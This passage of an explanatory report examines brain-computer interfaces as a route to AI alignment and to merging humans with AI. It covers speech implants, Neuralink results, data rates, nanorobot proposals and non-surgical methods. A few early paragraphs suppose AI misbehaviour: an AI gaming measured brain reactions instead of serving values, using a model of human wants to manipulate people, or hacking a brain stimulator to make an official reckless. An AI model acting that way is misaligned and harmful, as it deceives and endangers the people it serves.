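bits, so it would take more than five readings to equal one reliable answer. Someone who wore a headset all day could easily provide that many. *Cause Area*, a 2022 proposal for funding brain technology, imagines smart glasses that record what a person is looking at while a sensor picks up their moral reaction to it.

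More readings cancel out random errors, but they don't help if the signal measures the wrong thing. A smoker can crave a cigarette and sincerely want to quit. Someone may enjoy flattery, or be disgusted by a video of an operation they are glad took place. Brain activity might reveal these reactions accurately without showing which ones the person endorses on reflection. Calibration doesn't solve this, because the decoder learns from people's reports about themselves, which can be mistaken.

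Training an AI to maximise the measured reaction would make the problem worse, because the AI would look for whatever produced the strongest signal, even where that signal no longer matched the person's values. *Cause Area* accepts that designers would have to guard against this if they made measured well-being part of an AI's goal. It also raises the possibility that human values belong to groups of people and can't be found in any single brain.

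*Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?* argues that alignment is difficult because it is hard to get an AI's thinking to aim at any chosen goal at all, not because data on human values is scarce. An AI could have an excellent model of what people want and ignore it, or use it to manipulate them. Brain data would still help developers who could already direct an AI but needed a better description of the goal.

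Before this use became worthwhile, researchers would have to show that brain data improve a model's predictions of people's considered judgements by more than extra questions or video of their faces would. They would also need a dependable way to make an AI act on what it had learned. Investment in 2026, including the money behind Merge Labs and Bashkansky's move to a headband company, makes the improvement in predictions more likely by making sensors better and more common. It does much less to help make an AI act on what it has learned. Some of the necessary equipment already exists, and an experiment with current headsets wouldn't have to wait for governments to slow AI down.

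### Developing protective devices first

*Cause Area* argues for "differential neurotechnology development", which means creating the most beneficial or protective brain technologies before the others. Devices that only read the brain would be early candidates because they can't stimulate it. An AI that hacked a stimulator meant to restrain impulsive behaviour could use it to make a government official more reckless or vengeful. A read-only device would still show a manipulative AI whether its attempts to change someone's values were working.

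Another candidate is an accurate lie detector. Companies that control the most powerful AI chips could ask buyers to promise not to build certain dangerous systems, and refuse to sell to anyone who failed a lie-detector test about that promise. That would help enforce the kind of pause Istvan wanted, but the detector would have to be very accurate. If 1 buyer in 100 was lying and the test was right 90 per cent of the time, it would miss a tenth of the liars, and only about 1 in 12 of the buyers it flagged would be lying.

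It is often unclear which research is protective. Sotala and Yampolskiy make this point about technology in general, noting that better communication networks might give an AI more machines to attack or might be harder to attack. The same is true of brain research, where better recordings could improve a safe sensor but could also help engineers aim a stimulator or help police question a dissident.

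Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, set out more ordinary conditions for using implants to enhance healthy people: licensed surgeons, certified devices and security standards. Manufacturers would be liable for harm from a malfunction if the user was clearly not at fault. These rules would still leave hard cases, such as an implant that acted on a passing thought its user couldn't control. Safety certification also wouldn't resolve another of their concerns, the pressure on people to use such devices, especially soldiers, who are expected to obey orders.

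*Cause Area* estimates that, with a concerted effort, brain technologies already in development could become useful for AI safety within 10 to 20 years, or between about 2032 and 2042. It puts spending on brain and spinal technology other than drugs at around $4 billion a year, with almost none going to projects that aim to develop protective devices before risky ones. The investments of 2026 don't change that. Merge Labs, for example, hopes to write to the brain as well as read from it. Slower progress in AI would leave more time to develop the protective devices first, but they would still need funding, and the calls for a slowdown cover AI but not implants.

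## What brain implants can carry between brain and computer

Merging with AI requires a link that carries enough information both into and out of the brain. The best implants now let paralysed people produce words at about half the speed of ordinary conversation. Implants send far less information into the brain than they take out, and they do not send anything resembling an idea.

### From a neuron to a sentence

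The most fully documented speech implant belongs to a man known as T15, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. He can no longer speak clearly, but the neurons there still fire when he tries. The system turns their firing into words in five steps:

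1. Each electrode measures the voltage around it 30,000 times a second, and software filters out slow drifts and noise shared by neighbouring electrodes.
2. The software counts a spike, the brief pulse of a firing neuron, whenever the voltage drops below −4.5 times its typical size. It also measures the signal's power in the frequency range where spikes occur, which makes two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds.
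3. A neural network trained on sentences that T15 has already tried to say estimates which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting. It updates the estimate every 80 milliseconds.
4. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the likeliest sentence.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the illness can read them out.

The threshold in the second step is strict enough that background noise, if it followed a bell curve, would cross it by chance only about once every ten seconds. More than 90 per cent of T15's electrodes register at least two spikes a second, so nearly all of the spikes on those electrodes must come from neurons.

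In simplified form, the fourth step gives each possible sentence *W* a score:

$$\text{score}(W) = \log P_{\text{brain}}(W) + \alpha \log P_{\text{language}}(W).$$

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the sounds that the network detected, and the second measures how plausible the sentence is as English. The number *α* sets how much plausibility counts. Including plausibility fills many gaps in an unclear signal, but mistakes then tend to come out as fluent English. For example, one sentence that T15 rated "mostly correct" was about a video game for killer whales.

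The electrodes take 7.7 million voltage readings a second, which software reduces to 25,600 numbers, then to about 500 probabilities, and finally to about one word. A company can therefore advertise a very high data rate for an implant even if its user communicates slowly.

T15 used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. With his previous device, a head-controlled mouse, he had averaged 6.3. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2 per cent of the words right. In his own conversation, he rated 53 per cent of the decoded sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13 per cent, and accepted 26 per cent as mostly correct. At 99.2 per cent word accuracy, about 92 per cent of ten-word sentences would be perfect, so decoding was much less accurate in conversation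 than in the tests, although he used an older decoder for most of his conversation.

### What Neuralink has shown

Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, four times as many as T15 has. It is also wireless, whereas T15's wires pass through his skin and a carer needs about 20 minutes a day to connect him. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a fan site's summary of the company's announcements, reports 21 recipients by January 2026, with trials in the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and Britain.

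By 25 November Neuralink was claiming more than 30. That day it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. According to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026), LINK will test whether patients can control digital devices in ways that make them more independent, and whether the implant stays safe and reliable. The FDA has approved the trial but not the implant (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

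Neuralink's most striking speech result appeared on X on 28 October. One participant had reached 75 words per minute in his or her first week, with 5.8 per cent of words wrong, as *«Телепатия»* (2026) reports. Here it is beside results from journals, each of which also comes from a single person:

| Speech implant | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary | In a journal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
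| First 2023 system | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 | Yes |
| Second 2023 system | 78 | 25% | 1,024 | Yes |
| T15 in tests, mouthing words silently | 50 | 3.5% | 125,000 | Yes |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 | No |

The figures for the 2023 systems come from two reviews, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* and *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. Neuralink seems to have nearly matched their speed with far fewer errors and a wireless device, which would be real progress. But with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, only about 55 per cent of ten-word sentences are perfect, and one person's first week can't show how well the implant works for others or how long it lasts.

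Neuralink has also decoded imagined speech. In September it released a 23-second video in which Kenneth Schock, who has ALS, imagined saying "I love you" and a copy of his old voice spoke the words. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) reports that this requires a deliberate mental act and the implant doesn't pick up passing thoughts or memories. Other researchers decoded inner speech in real time in 2025, but their accuracy was unstable.

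In late October Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at a participant's home and connected his implant to Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. The user imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and Grok carries it out on the computer. The participant also phoned his wife, who heard the synthetic voice. RBC-Ukraine notes that Neuralink released no accuracy figures. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) contrasts the company's announcements with academic teams' peer-reviewed papers.

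This prototype is a better example of an implant calling an AI model than Arbaugh opening a chatbot with a cursor, but the implant does nothing more after it decodes the command. Grok then responds as if the user had typed the command, and the user sees the result on a screen.

The prototype also detects when the user means to speak, so it can start listening without a button. That detection has to be reliable, because an agent that controls someone's computer can do damage if it acts on the wrong sentence. *Don't put words in my mouth* (Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues, 2025) found that merely hearing speech can falsely activate a speech implant.

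### Comparing devices that move a cursor

Researchers usually measure cursor control by asking someone to select highlighted squares in a grid. If the grid has *N* squares and the person makes *C* correct and *E* wrong selections in *t* seconds, the rate in bits per second is

$$B = \frac{(C - E)\log_2(N-1)}{t}.$$

Three patients in a 2017 Stanford study scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implact*. T15 scored 2.9 on a grid of 196 squares, which is about one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Neuralink says that able-bodied people score 8 to 10 with a mouse, that several of its participants have reached that range, and that one, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. If these figures are accurate, Neuralink's cursor control is well ahead of the published results.

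The score depends on the task, though. When T15 used a coarser grid of 36 squares, his implant scored only 1.7 bits per second, while an ordinary eye tracker scored 2.6. The eye tracker had scored 0.8 on the finer grid. A fair comparison between devices would need the same grid and the same formula.

Neuralink is also reusing what it learns from one brain in others. Its participants have recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. In one experiment, engineers took a cursor decoder trained on one participant, kept 99 per cent of it unchanged, and used it for another. It outperformed the second person's existing decoder. This suggests that brains represent hand movements, though not necessarily ideas, in fairly similar ways, which should shorten the set-up for new patients.

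Paradromics reports that its implant, Connexus, reached more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark, with a total delay of 56 milliseconds. The company says this rate is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink or the academic BrainGate trials have demonstrated. But the benchmark measures how much information the hardware can collect, which may be much more than a patient can deliberately send. The company ran it before starting its clinical trials, and the first patient in its trial received an implant only in June 2026, according to Paradromics (2026).

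Less invasive devices generally collect less data. Paradromics puts Synchron's implant, which has electrodes threaded into a blood vessel, at no more than about 2 bits per second, a hundredth or less of Paradromics's own benchmark. China has already approved an implant called NEO for medical use, while Neuralink's is still experimental. NEO requires surgery, although RBC-Ukraine calls it non-invasive. Its eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain without entering the tissue, and they help people with paralysed hands to grasp things using a robotic glove. NEO's approval shows that a simple implant can be useful enough to sell, but merging with AI would require a far more capable one.

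### Why writing is cruder than reading

To stimulate the brain, a computer chooses an electrode and sets the strength, length and frequency of its pulses, but it can't choose which of the nearby cells will fire. A common approximation for the current *I* needed to excite a cell at distance *r* is

$$I = K r^2,$$

where *K* depends on the type of cell. With a plausible value of 1,300 microamps per square millimetre, a pulse of 20 microamps reaches about 0.12 millimetres. At 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius contains about 240 neurons. The real number varies a great deal, and the current also excites fibres that pass through the area from cells elsewhere.

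A recording electrode also picks up several neurons at once, but software can compensate by combining signals from many electrodes and using the context of the sentence. Stimulation errors can't be corrected this way, because the signal can't be undone once the wrong cells have fired.

The other difficulty is knowing which patterns to write into the brain. A decoder can learn from labelled examples because T15 tries to say a sentence that the computer already has. Nobody can supply equivalent examples for a new thought, so researchers would have to stimulate a pattern of cells, ask the person what they experienced, and try again. With 40 electrodes, each on or off, there are 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about a trillion, and trying one every second would take about 35,000 years. A clever search could skip most of them, but it would need some theory of how the brain encodes ideas, which doesn't exist.

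Stimulation works best where the brain or a sense organ has a simple layout. In the retina, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, so a pulse in one place makes a person see a spot of light in the corresponding place. A European trial published in 2025 used this layout to treat people who had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons put a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels under the retina, and glasses projected images onto it. Of the 32 people who completed a year, 26 could read substantially more of an eye chart than before. However, the chip sits in the eye and relies on the rest of the visual system to interpret the signal, and no one has found a similar map for abstract thoughts.

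Two-way implants exist only as early experiments. The website Live in the Future describes an epilepsy patient who controlled robotic legs worn by another person. The patient's electrodes detected the intention to take a step and returned a sensation of walking, both with 92 per cent accuracy. If each sensation stood for one of two options, it carried at most about 0.6 bits. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* calls the speech implants one-directional because they don't stimulate the brain to give their users feedback.

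### Six bits a second

A speed of 75 words per minute, at five letters a word, comes to

$$\frac{75 \times 5}{60} = 6.25\ \text{letters per second}.$$

Each letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but real English is much more predictable. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a usual range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. By that measure, Neuralink's participant was sending between 6 and 9 bits per second, before allowing for errors. The table applies the same calculation to other word speeds and compares the results with published estimates made in other ways.

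| Activity | Bits per second | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T15 at home, 56 words per minute | 5–7 | Letters |
| Neuralink participant, 75 words per minute | 6–9 | Letters |
| Conversation, 160 words per minute | 13–20 | Letters |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables |
| Human behaviour in general | 10 | Average over many tasks |

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites the estimate of 39 bits per second for speech, which is two or three times the letter-based figure for conversation. The two differ mainly in how much context they use. The letter-based figure assumes a reader who can use everything that came before. The 39-bit estimate multiplies the number of syllables per second by the information in each, judged from only the syllable before. With less context, each syllable is harder to predict and so counts for more bits. Comparing Neuralink's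 6 bits per second with 39 therefore makes the implant look worse than it is. When both are measured in the same way, its user was communicating at a little under half the speed of conversation.

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second covers a broader range of activities but counts only what changes the outcome. Jiang explains that it measures how much uncertainty about the result a person removes each second. For typing, it counts which keys a person chooses but not how hard they press them. The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, so conversation at 13 or 39 bits per second doesn't contradict it.

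Zheng and Meister's figure for the senses is a billion bits per second. The retina sends the brain about a hundredth of that, because it compresses the picture first.

### What this means for Musk's premise

Musk promised on 30 October that Neuralink's output "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Results so far are far below that. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), Neuralink's target for its speech trial is 140 words per minute, slower than the 160 of ordinary conversation. The company could well reach it, because paralysed patients know what they want to say but can't move the muscles to say it, and an implant removes that obstacle.

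Healthy people don't have that bottleneck. If their main limit is in the brain, as Zheng and Meister's comparison of tasks suggests, a faster channel would do little to help them keep up with AI. Zheng and Meister suggest, half-jokingly, that typing through a Neuralink with a huge number of electrodes might eventually be as fast as talking on the phone. To show that an implant can do much better than speech, Neuralink would need a participant who communicates new ideas much faster than a healthy person can talk, and it has not reported one.

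The best published reply comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* summarises it, they accept that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but deny that it applies to the unconscious control of movement. That control involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and, they argue, carries most of the information a person handles. Walking across a rocky beach, for example, requires many adjustments that people make unconsciously.

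If they are right, a high-bandwidth connection could greatly help someone control a robotic arm or an artificial body, where thousands of small corrections matter. It would help less with Musk's purpose, because telling an AI what to do or following its reasoning relies on deliberate thought, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski agree that the limit seems to hold there.

An implant that picked up unspoken reactions, as Bashkansky's headband is meant to, would help the AI understand its user but would not help the user understand the AI any faster.

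### Surgery, scars and lost signals

An implant also has to keep working for years inside living tissue. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some threads pulled out of his brain and his cursor became slower and less accurate, according to a Neuralink statement quoted in Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Musk later said that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working, compared with 39 per cent (about 400 of 1,024) in the second recipient. After Neuralink changed its methods, it reported better signals in 18 of the next 20 people.

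Arbaugh could still play chess with roughly 150 working electrodes, which is encouraging for patients and shows that the number of electrodes is a poor estimate of how much a person can communicate.

Scarring is a slower problem. The body treats an electrode as a foreign object and surrounds it with scar tissue, which can separate it from the neurons it records. A neuron's spikes are hard to pick out from more than about a tenth of a millimetre away, so even a thin layer matters. Neuralink makes its threads thin and flexible partly to limit the damage. T15's electrodes are stiffer, but nearly all of them still detected spikes after 19 months, and the patterns for speech changed only slowly. He is only one person, though, and a healthy thirty-year-old who merged with AI would need the link to last for decades or face repeated operations to replace it.

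Neuralink reports no serious harm caused by its device. If that claim covers the 21 people who had implants by January 2026, it is good news but weak statistical evidence of safety. Even if each recipient had a 13 per cent chance of serious harm, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 21 escaped it (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The true risk is probably much lower than 13 per cent, but a trial of this size can't show that.

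No published trial has shown that an implant improves a healthy person's reasoning. Current trials don't test for this. They enrol people with paralysis or speech loss and measure whether they can communicate and use a computer. The nearest result in humans is a 2018 experiment on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. Researchers stimulated the hippocampus with patterns based on each patient's own activity during successful recall, and scores on a memory test rose by about a third. That goes further than Bostrom's example of a rat choosing between two levers, but the patients were not healthy volunteers, and the experiment tested whether they remembered pictures for longer, not whether they reasoned better.

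## Whether nanorobots and other methods without electrodes could do better

Nobody has built a nanorobot that can find a brain cell, record its signals and transmit them. The closest working devices are tiny particles, switched on by an outside magnet or light source, that have stimulated brain cells in animals but not recorded from them. Ultrasound can cover far more of the brain than electrodes, but its main version measures blood flow, which changes too slowly to follow speech. Some of these methods might make surgery unnecessary, but none has yet carried as much usable information as T15's speech implant.

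### A robot at every synapse

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed plan for connecting a brain to the cloud with nanorobots. Its twelve authors include Robert Freitas, who has designed medical nanorobots on paper since the 1990s, and a member of Kurzweil's company. The paper proposes three kinds of nanorobot: one for neurons, one for the glial cells that support them, and one for synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

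| Machine | Volume in cubic micrometres | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | 10 | About 86 billion, one in each neuron | Detects spikes where the neuron's outgoing fibre begins |
| Gliabot | 10 | About 85 billion, one in each glial cell | Monitors the cell and helps to relay data |
| Synaptobot | 0.5 | 24 to 242 trillion | Records the signals that arrive at synapses |

The system would work like this:

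1. Medical staff inject the robots into the bloodstream, which carries them to the brain's capillaries. These lie only about 40 micrometres apart, so every neuron is within two or three cells of one.
2. The robots cross the blood-brain barrier, the layer of tightly joined cells that keeps most substances in the blood out of the brain.
3. Endoneurobots and gliabots enter their cells. A trillion transport robots bring in the synaptobots, 24 at a time, in about ten trips each.
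4. Each robot detects spikes with transistors about 15 nanometres across and records their timing to within a tenth of a millisecond.
5. The synaptobots pass their data to the endoneurobots, which feed it into optical fibres laid through the brain. Transmitters in or near the skull send it on to a supercomputer connected to the cloud.

### What the data rate means

Martins and colleagues estimate that 4.31 × 10¹⁵ spikes reach the brain's synapses every second. At nearly 13 bits per spike, that comes to

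$$4.31 \times 10^{15} \times 12.8 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{16}\ \text{bits per second},$$

about 55 billion times the million bits per second that a radio like the N1's can send on 10 milliwatts.

But most of this data is repetition. A neuron sends the same spike to thousands of synapses, and the plan's total includes it once for each synapse. Dividing by the average of 2,800 synapses per neuron leaves roughly 2 × 10¹³ bits per second. That correction is crude, since synapses don't pass on every spike, but the original number is uncertain too. Martins and colleagues cite estimates for the whole brain that range from about 10¹¹ to more than 10²⁹ bits per second.

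Even a perfect recording would capture only spikes, not ideas. The Neuralink participant's rate of 6 to 9 bits per second measured output that was already in words.

The data would also have to travel from the person's head to the cloud. One of the largest transatlantic cables of the 2010s carried 160 trillion bits per second, so a single merged person would need about 345 such cables. Martins and colleagues recognise this as the ultimate bottleneck and would send only the data relevant to a particular use, such as sights or sounds. That is sensible, but someone would first have to know which of the brain's signals are relevant and what they mean, and using more robots would not provide that knowledge.

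The plan covers writing to the brain in much less detail than reading from it. It raises the possibility that robots could one day transfer knowledge almost instantly, with the caveat that injected facts might not bring understanding, which growing with AI would require. In Medical Xpress' *A future 'human brain/cloud interface' will give people instant access* (2019), Martins pointed to an experiment called BrainNet as an early step. Two people watched a game like Tetris while electrodes on their scalps detected whether they wanted to rotate a block. Magnetic pulses passed their decisions to a third person, who couldn't see the game and had to choose whether to rotate it. Five groups of three averaged 81 per cent accuracy, which amounts to at most 0.3 bits of information per decision.

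### Whether anyone could build the robots

The robots would be made of diamondoid, a family of stiff, diamond-like carbon structures, in a "nanofactory" that assembles products molecule by molecule. No such factory exists, although Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle lead a collaboration that aims to build one.

Scientists have long disagreed about whether machines could build structures by guiding molecules into place. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea in the 1980s, argued that they could build almost any stable structure this way. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that ribosomes, which make the proteins in living cells, build precise structures without such fingers. Smalley answered that ribosomes need water and make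 only a limited range of materials.

Drexler was right that molecular machines can exist, because every cell contains them. But a ribosome is very different from a diamond robot with a motor and a computer, and nobody has made even one of the trillions of robots that the 2019 plan needs.

### Space, power and heat

The skull may not have room for all the robots. With one synaptobot per synapse, the synaptobots would take up about 120 cubic centimetres, or 9 per cent of the brain's volume, which Martins and colleagues consider just within a proposed safety limit of 1 to 10 per cent. However, the optical fibres would add another 30 cubic centimetres and the other robots nearly 2, bringing the total to about 11 per cent, roughly the volume of all the fluid around the brain. If each synaptobot monitored ten synapses, as the plan also allows, the total would fall to about 3 per cent.

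Heat is probably a harder problem. The plan mentions heat as a design concern but has no budget for power or heat. It does suggest a processor for each synaptobot that performs about 100 million operations per second. According to a principle of physics named after Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If each operation erased just one bit, and all the processors ran constantly, they would produce

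$$(2.42 \times 10^{14}) \times 10^{8} \times (3 \times 10^{-21}) \approx 70\ \text{watts}.$$

The brain itself produces 15 to 25 watts of heat. Real processors also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The designers could use fewer robots, leave the processors idle most of the time, or use reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits. Any of these might make the design workable, but the designers would need to show that one does.

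Transmission would need even more power. A conventional implant radio uses 10 nanojoules per bit, so sending all the data wirelessly would take about 550 megawatts, the output of a large power station. The transmitters would have to be nearly 300 million times more efficient to send it on 2 watts. This is another reason to send only a tiny part of the data.

### Reaching the right cell and getting out again

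An endoneurobot would be about 2 micrometres across. Martins and colleagues suggest that some robots could slip through natural gaps in the blood-brain barrier, but the gaps they mention are only half a micrometre wide, and one of the two studies they cite looked at damaged blood vessels in frogs. They also suggest imitating white blood cells, which are much larger and squeeze through by making the barrier's cells move apart. This is more plausible because it happens in nature, though a robot would have to trigger the same response.

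Inside a neuron, a synaptobot would move at no more than about 1 micrometre per second to avoid damaging the cell, so travelling 10 centimetres along a nerve fibre would take more than a day. Some fibres would be too narrow for a cube-shaped synaptobot, which would measure 0.8 micrometres on each side. In the bundle joining the brain's two halves, 10 to 30 per cent of the fibres are less than 0.5 micrometres wide. A long, thin synaptobot might fit, or the robot might have to travel outside the fibre.

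Martins and colleagues expect the robots not to provoke the brain's immune cells, and they describe the procedure as fully reversible. Both claims are predictions, because the robots don't exist. Reversing the procedure would require getting every robot, including any that had broken down, out of its cell and back across the blood-brain barrier.

Medical Xpress reports that getting nanoparticles and nanorobots safely into the brain through the bloodstream may be the greatest challenge. Researchers have made some progress with nanoparticles and simple devices.

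### Electronics that travel on immune cells

The most impressive device so far comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025) made solar cells 10 micrometres wide and about 0.2 micrometres thick and attached them to monocytes, white blood cells that can cross the blood-brain barrier and travel to inflamed tissue. They call the method Circulatronics.

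The team caused inflammation deep in the brains of mice by injecting a bacterial substance, then put 2 million of the hybrids into each animal's bloodstream. In the three mice they measured, an average of about 14,000 devices had lodged in the brain three days later. Almost none lodged there when the team injected the devices without the monocytes, or when the mice had no inflammation.

The researchers then shone near-infrared light through the head, which made the devices produce a small voltage. To see whether this stimulated neurons, they divided 18 mice into four groups and counted cells containing a protein that neurons make after being active.

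| What the mice received | Mice | Active cells per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrids and light | 4 | 318 |
| Hybrids, no light | 5 | 108 |
| Monocytes and light | 5 | 76 |
| Monocytes, no light | 4 | 73 |

The extra activity faded within a few tens of micrometres of the inflamed area. In a separate test on five mice, 14 of the 64 recorded neurons fired more in response to the light.

This is strong evidence that electronics can enter a living brain from the blood and stimulate it without surgery, but much weaker evidence for a merge with AI. The devices can't record, and the method needs inflamed tissue to target, which a healthy brain lacks. Only 0.7 per cent of the devices reached the brain. At that rate, delivering a synaptobot for every synapse would mean injecting about 17 litres of them, more than three times the volume of a person's blood. Yadav and colleagues hope to improve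 the rate and to use other cells for other targets.

The devices also can't be controlled individually, because the light switches on all those in its path together. The team made two versions that respond to different colours, so it could control two groups separately, but 14,000 devices in two groups still provide only two channels.

The safety results are encouraging but limited. Eight mice with the hybrids behaved like untreated mice, and the hybrids had cleared from the body's main organs after ten days. Devices the team injected directly into the brain were still there six months later, which would be a problem for a patient who wanted them removed, though the two mice examined at that point showed no sign of poisoning. The NIH Common Fund, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, still described safety and effectiveness in humans as undetermined in July 2026.

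Some injectable electronics are a middle option between this method and an ordinary implant. Martins and colleagues describe a flexible mesh that is injected into the brain through a needle about 100 micrometres wide and then unfolds. In experiments, it lasted at least a year without the scarring that stiffer electrodes cause, and it recorded from neurons for eight months or more. The mesh seems closer to practical use for reading brain activity, but it still uses electrodes and needs an opening in the skull.

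### Particles that respond to magnets

Magnetoelectric nanoparticles convert a magnetic field into an electric one. In the usual design, a cobalt ferrite core changes shape slightly in a magnetic field and squeezes a barium titanate shell, which produces a voltage under pressure. Yue, Guduru and colleagues (2012), in *Magneto-Electric Nano-Particles for Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, proposed using them to stimulate the brain, based on computer simulations of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

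Nguyen, Vriesman and colleagues (2020) have since tried it in mice, as described in *4009 Magneto-electric nanoparticles (MENs) cobalt ferrite-barrium titanate (CoFe2O4–BaTiO3) for non-invasive neuromodulation*. They injected particles into the animals' veins, used a strong magnet to draw the particles to the outer part of the brain, and then activated them with a field about a tenth as strong. According to the review *Nanotechnology Enables Novel Modalities for Neuromodulation*, particles of this kind made neurons respond quickly without causing noticeable inflammation.

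Other particles twist in a magnetic field and push on the cells around them. *Remote Magnetomechanical Neuromodulation Uncovers Therapeutic Mechanisms for Alleviating Parkinsonian Symptoms* reports that magnetic discs placed deep in the brain let researchers control the movements of healthy mice and restored much of the movement that other mice had lost to a severe form of Parkinson's. In *Magnetic‐Driven Torque‐Induced Electrical Stimulation for Millisecond‐Scale Wireless Neuromodulation*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined twisting discs with particles that produce a voltage, and triggered activity in the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion, with millisecond precision.

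These results are promising for medicine, where stimulating a whole region can be enough to relieve a symptom, but the evidence is still limited. The review *Crosstalk-free optical indicator-actuator combinations for bidirectional optogenetics* describes as an open concern the safety of cobalt ferrite and barium titanate particles in living tissue. It also says that a newer version, which embeds magnetic discs in fibres, needs to be tested in larger samples and for longer.

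Reading the brain with such particles is much less advanced. In principle, a firing neuron's electric field would change a particle's magnetism, and a scanner outside the head would detect the change. Martins suggested in 2019 that this could help get signals out of the skull. But *Magnetoelectric nanomaterials for wireless peripheral nervous system interfacing* describes only theoretical or simulated studies of recording.

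*Magnetoelectric Nanoparticle‐Based Wireless Brain–Computer Interface* explains one reason why reading is hard. The electric field inside a neuron's membrane is very strong, about 100,000 volts per centimetre, but only a small part of it leaks out, and charged atoms in the surrounding fluid quickly cancel that part. At a distance *x* from the membrane, the leaked field *E*₀ falls to roughly

$$E(x) = E_0\,e^{-x/\lambda},$$

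where *λ* is less than a nanometre. Five nanometres away, less than 1 per cent remains. A particle therefore has to attach itself to the membrane to detect much, and drifting near a neuron isn't enough.

### What Subsense has to show

Subsense, which Kurzweil advises, wants its inhaled nanoparticles to read the brain as well as stimulate it. The route makes sense because some drugs reach the brain from the nose without crossing the blood-brain barrier, but usually only a small fraction of the dose gets there.

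International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface* reports that Subsense hopes to start human trials as early as 2027, with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy as the likely first uses. That choice fits the research, since stimulation, if it worked, might improve both conditions even without precise reading of brain activity. Subsense has so far shown only a mock-up of its cap, and Oreskovic says the technology is years from being available, if it ever leaves the laboratory.

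To support Kurzweil's larger hopes, Subsense would have to show that inhaled particles can reach chosen parts of a human brain and that the cap can read individual signals from them. If the particles are magnetoelectric, they will also have to attach to neurons.

### Reading and writing with ultrasound

Ultrasound companies have an easier route to reading the brain because they measure blood flow instead of trying to detect spikes directly. Active neurons receive more blood, and red blood cells scatter sound waves, so a scanner can map changes in blood flow. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that this could provide a million independent measurements across the brain, each from a spot less than a millimetre wide. By contrast, according to the paper, a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain.

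The skull is a serious obstacle to ultrasound because it absorbs and distorts sound. The best earlier ultrasound recordings of brain activity came from people or animals with part of the skull removed. In June 2026 Aleph released what it believes is the most detailed ultrasound image of blood vessels in a living human brain taken through an intact skull. The image is a real advance if it holds up, and the company published its data and software for others to check. However, it shows only where the vessels are and does not reveal what the person was thinking.

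Blood flow also responds slowly, typically peaking about five seconds after the neurons fire. In ordinary conversation, a person says another 13 words in that time. A cubic millimetre of the cortex also contains tens of thousands of neurons, whose separate signals blur together. Ultrasound might therefore be good at detecting a mood, an image or a general topic, which could be useful to an AI assistant, but following someone's sentences would be difficult.

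Merge Labs hopes to do better than electrodes by adding molecules that make neural activity easier to detect. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that the company plans to read the brain through changes in blood flow. Its co-founder Mikhail Shapiro, quoted in Sourcery's *Merge Labs Raises $252M from OpenAI, Bain, & Gabe Newell*, wants to reach deep into the brain "without sticking invasive stuff into brain tissue".

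The molecules could solve the problem of slow blood flow if they responded directly to a neuron's activity. BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an online database, describes them as engineered proteins and lists the device as preclinical, with no published human data. If neurons have to make these proteins, users will need gene therapy. Gene therapy would avoid surgery, but it might not appeal to healthy people any more than an implant would.

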